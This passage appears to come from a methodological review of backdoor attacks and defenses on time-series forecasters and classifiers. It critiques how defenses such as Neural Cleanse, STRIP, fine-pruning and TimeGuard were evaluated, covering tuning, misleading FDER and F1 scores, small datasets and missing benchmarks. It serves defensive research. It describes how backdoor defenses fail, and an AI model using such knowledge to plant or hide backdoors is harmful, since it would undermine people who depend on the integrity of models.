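Repeated runs matter because chance can make a useless defense look perfect. In one setting of the spiking study, activation clustering had an average detection rate of 33% with a standard error of 33 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. A single run could have shown either perfect detection or none.

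Much of the evidence on time series, including the tests of TSBA, FreqBack, BackTime and BadTime, comes from researchers who were proposing an attack and so benefit if existing defenses fail. In the spiking study, Riaño and colleagues gave the defender generous access to the model and clean data, but they tested fine-pruning without its fine-tuning step, arguing that this step would mainly restore accuracy rather than remove the backdoor. On forecasters, however, fine-tuning alone provided more than 90% of fine-pruning's benefit, so they may have omitted the more useful step.

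Poor results for older defenses benefit researchers who are proposing a new one. Participants in the European Space Agency competition instead had an incentive to make trigger reconstruction work. The organizers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse barely beat an empty answer, while the winner's error was 71% lower on the same models. The competition's simplifications helped both methods. If the organizers had published only their own results, trigger reconstruction would have looked nearly useless on forecasters.

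### Uneven tuning and hidden advantages

Adapting thirteen defenses left Nguyen and colleagues little time for the kind of effort the competition encouraged. They tried nine combinations of settings for PDB, six for fine-pruning, four for NAD and three each for Spectral and IMS. They describe fixed learning rates and no search for ABL and ESTI. Both defenses depend on how quickly the loss falls, so the learning rate could affect them greatly.

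TimeGuard's lead probably doesn't depend on careful tuning, since its search covered four combinations of settings. On PEMS03 under BackTime, changing the number of neighbors TimeGuard compares keeps the average FDER between 0.805 and 0.809. On Weather, every pool size tested gives a score above 0.75.

Two adapted defenses also had information that a real defender lacks. PDB knew the trigger's length, so its results may overstate how well it would work in practice. Spectral did badly even with the best-performing number of groups, so a poor choice of that number can't explain its failure.

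### When a higher score is not a better forecast

A forecast can be far from the attacker's target and still be wrong. Suppose 200 vehicles will pass a sensor and the attacker wants the model to predict 240. Without a defense, the triggered forecast is 230. The table compares two defenses that leave clean forecasts unchanged:

| | Triggered forecast | Attack error | Error against the true value | FDER |
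|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 230 | 10 | 30 | 0.500 |
| Defense A | 205 | 35 | 5 | 0.857 |
| Defense B | 340 | 100 | 140 | 0.950 |

Defense B gets the higher FDER even though its forecast is much worse than the one the attacker wanted, so a road authority would be better off with no defense.

This problem affects TimeGuard's main result, an attack error on PEMS03 that is on average 1.96 times PDB's across three attacks. Part of the difference comes from errors far above 40, which suggest that the trigger still disrupts the forecasts. If every attack error above 39.9 counts as 39.9, TimeGuard still does better, with an average of 39.3 compared with 25.7 for PDB, but the ratio falls to 1.53. This calculation assumes that all clean forecasters miss the target by the same amount as FEDformer.

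The attack success rate for classifiers also doesn't measure whether the output is correct. After a defense is applied, a model can stop assigning triggered heartbeats to the attacker's class but still misclassify them. Jiang and colleagues report success rates and clean accuracy but not accuracy on triggered inputs.

### How FDER handles useless defenses

A defense that retrains the model but has no effect on the backdoor can still average an FDER above 0.5, the score for doing nothing. Suppose retraining is equally likely to raise or lower the attack error by 20% and doesn't affect the clean error. A 20% increase gives an FDER of 0.583, and a 20% decrease gives 0.500 because negative gains count as zero, so the average is 0.542.

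The real averages for Spectral, TED and TED++ are about 0.52, so random variation could explain them. Without the zero limit, gains and losses would offset each other more evenly.

The F1 scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for detectors are misleading in a different way. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches. Their F1 scores never fall below 0.500, even when IBD-PSC has an AUROC of 0.047. A reader who saw only the F1 score would think the detector was guessing, but the AUROC shows that it separated triggered inputs from clean ones very well and usually rated the clean ones as more suspicious.

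Averages over forecasters can be just as misleading. PDB's score of 0.693 under Random on PEMS03 is the average of 0.913 on SimpleTM, 0.696 on FEDformer and 0.470 on TimesNet. Averages over a few cases can also make a defense look uniformly weak. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ABL and ESTI fail, based on the two methods' average of 0.497 on PEMS03 under Random and BackTime. But ESTI reaches 0.946 on SimpleTM with Weather, so it is better described as unpredictable.

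### Missing benchmarks and small datasets

A shared benchmark could prevent some of these problems by giving every team the same poisoned data, models and scoring code. BackdoorMBTI lists nine defenses, none of which supports time series. Six support images, text and audio, and the other three, including Neural Cleanse, support only images.

When code was available in BackdoorBench, a benchmark for defenses on classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to forecasting. They call for standardized benchmarks and evaluation methods for time series. The 45 models in the satellite competition are a start toward such a benchmark, but they share one architecture and use simple triggers.

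The datasets limit what a test can show. Coffee has only 28 test recordings, so a single recording changes the measured accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. PEMS03 has far more readings, but they come from one 91-day period. Nguyen and colleagues test on the last fifth, which covers about 18 days, and its thousands of windows overlap, so they aren't independent samples of traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe the Weather dataset inconsistently. They call it hourly data from 2010 to 2013, which would give at most 35,064 time steps, but they list 52,696, which would fit one year of readings taken every ten minutes. The mistake is probably only in the description and needn't affect the scores, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

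### Likely causes of the main failures

In the table below, "data" includes the forecasting task, and "test" includes the adaptation, settings and score. "Unclear" means the evidence doesn't clearly support either explanation.

| Failure | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse can't flag a classifier with two classes | Data | With two classes, its index is always 0.67 |
| Neural Cleanse doesn't remove TSBA | Unclear | The triggers are long, faint and different for every series, and no test separates these effects |
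| The organizers' trigger search does badly in the satellite competition | Test | Participants did much better on the same models |
| IMS barely affects most forecasters | Test | The errors hardly change, so the optimization probably made no progress |
| STRIP can't recognize triggered inputs to forecasters | Unclear | Shifting levels, dilution and fragile triggers could all produce scores near 0.5 |
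| The versions of STRIP and Neural Cleanse that ignore timing miss moved events | Test | The adaptations can't represent the trigger |
| Spectral, TED and TED++ leave most backdoors in forecasters | Unclear | Dilution is plausible, but nobody has tested these filters with every channel poisoned |
| TimeGuard fails when it selects whole windows | Data | Selecting each channel separately restores the protection |
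| ABL has almost no effect on forecasters | Unclear | Overlapping windows and continuous targets are plausible causes, but so are the untuned settings |
| ESTI works on some forecasters and strengthens the backdoor in others | Unclear | Nobody has counted how many poisoned windows it puts in the wrong pool |
| Fine-pruning makes sequence classifiers much less accurate | Unclear | The accuracy losses don't fit the stated stopping rule, and the test may have omitted fine-tuning |
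| Several repairs seem to harm TimesNet on PEMS03 | Test | The undefended model used for comparison was unusually accurate |
| Unlearning damages classifiers trained on about 20 recordings | Data | The defense isolates only one sample, which may be genuine |
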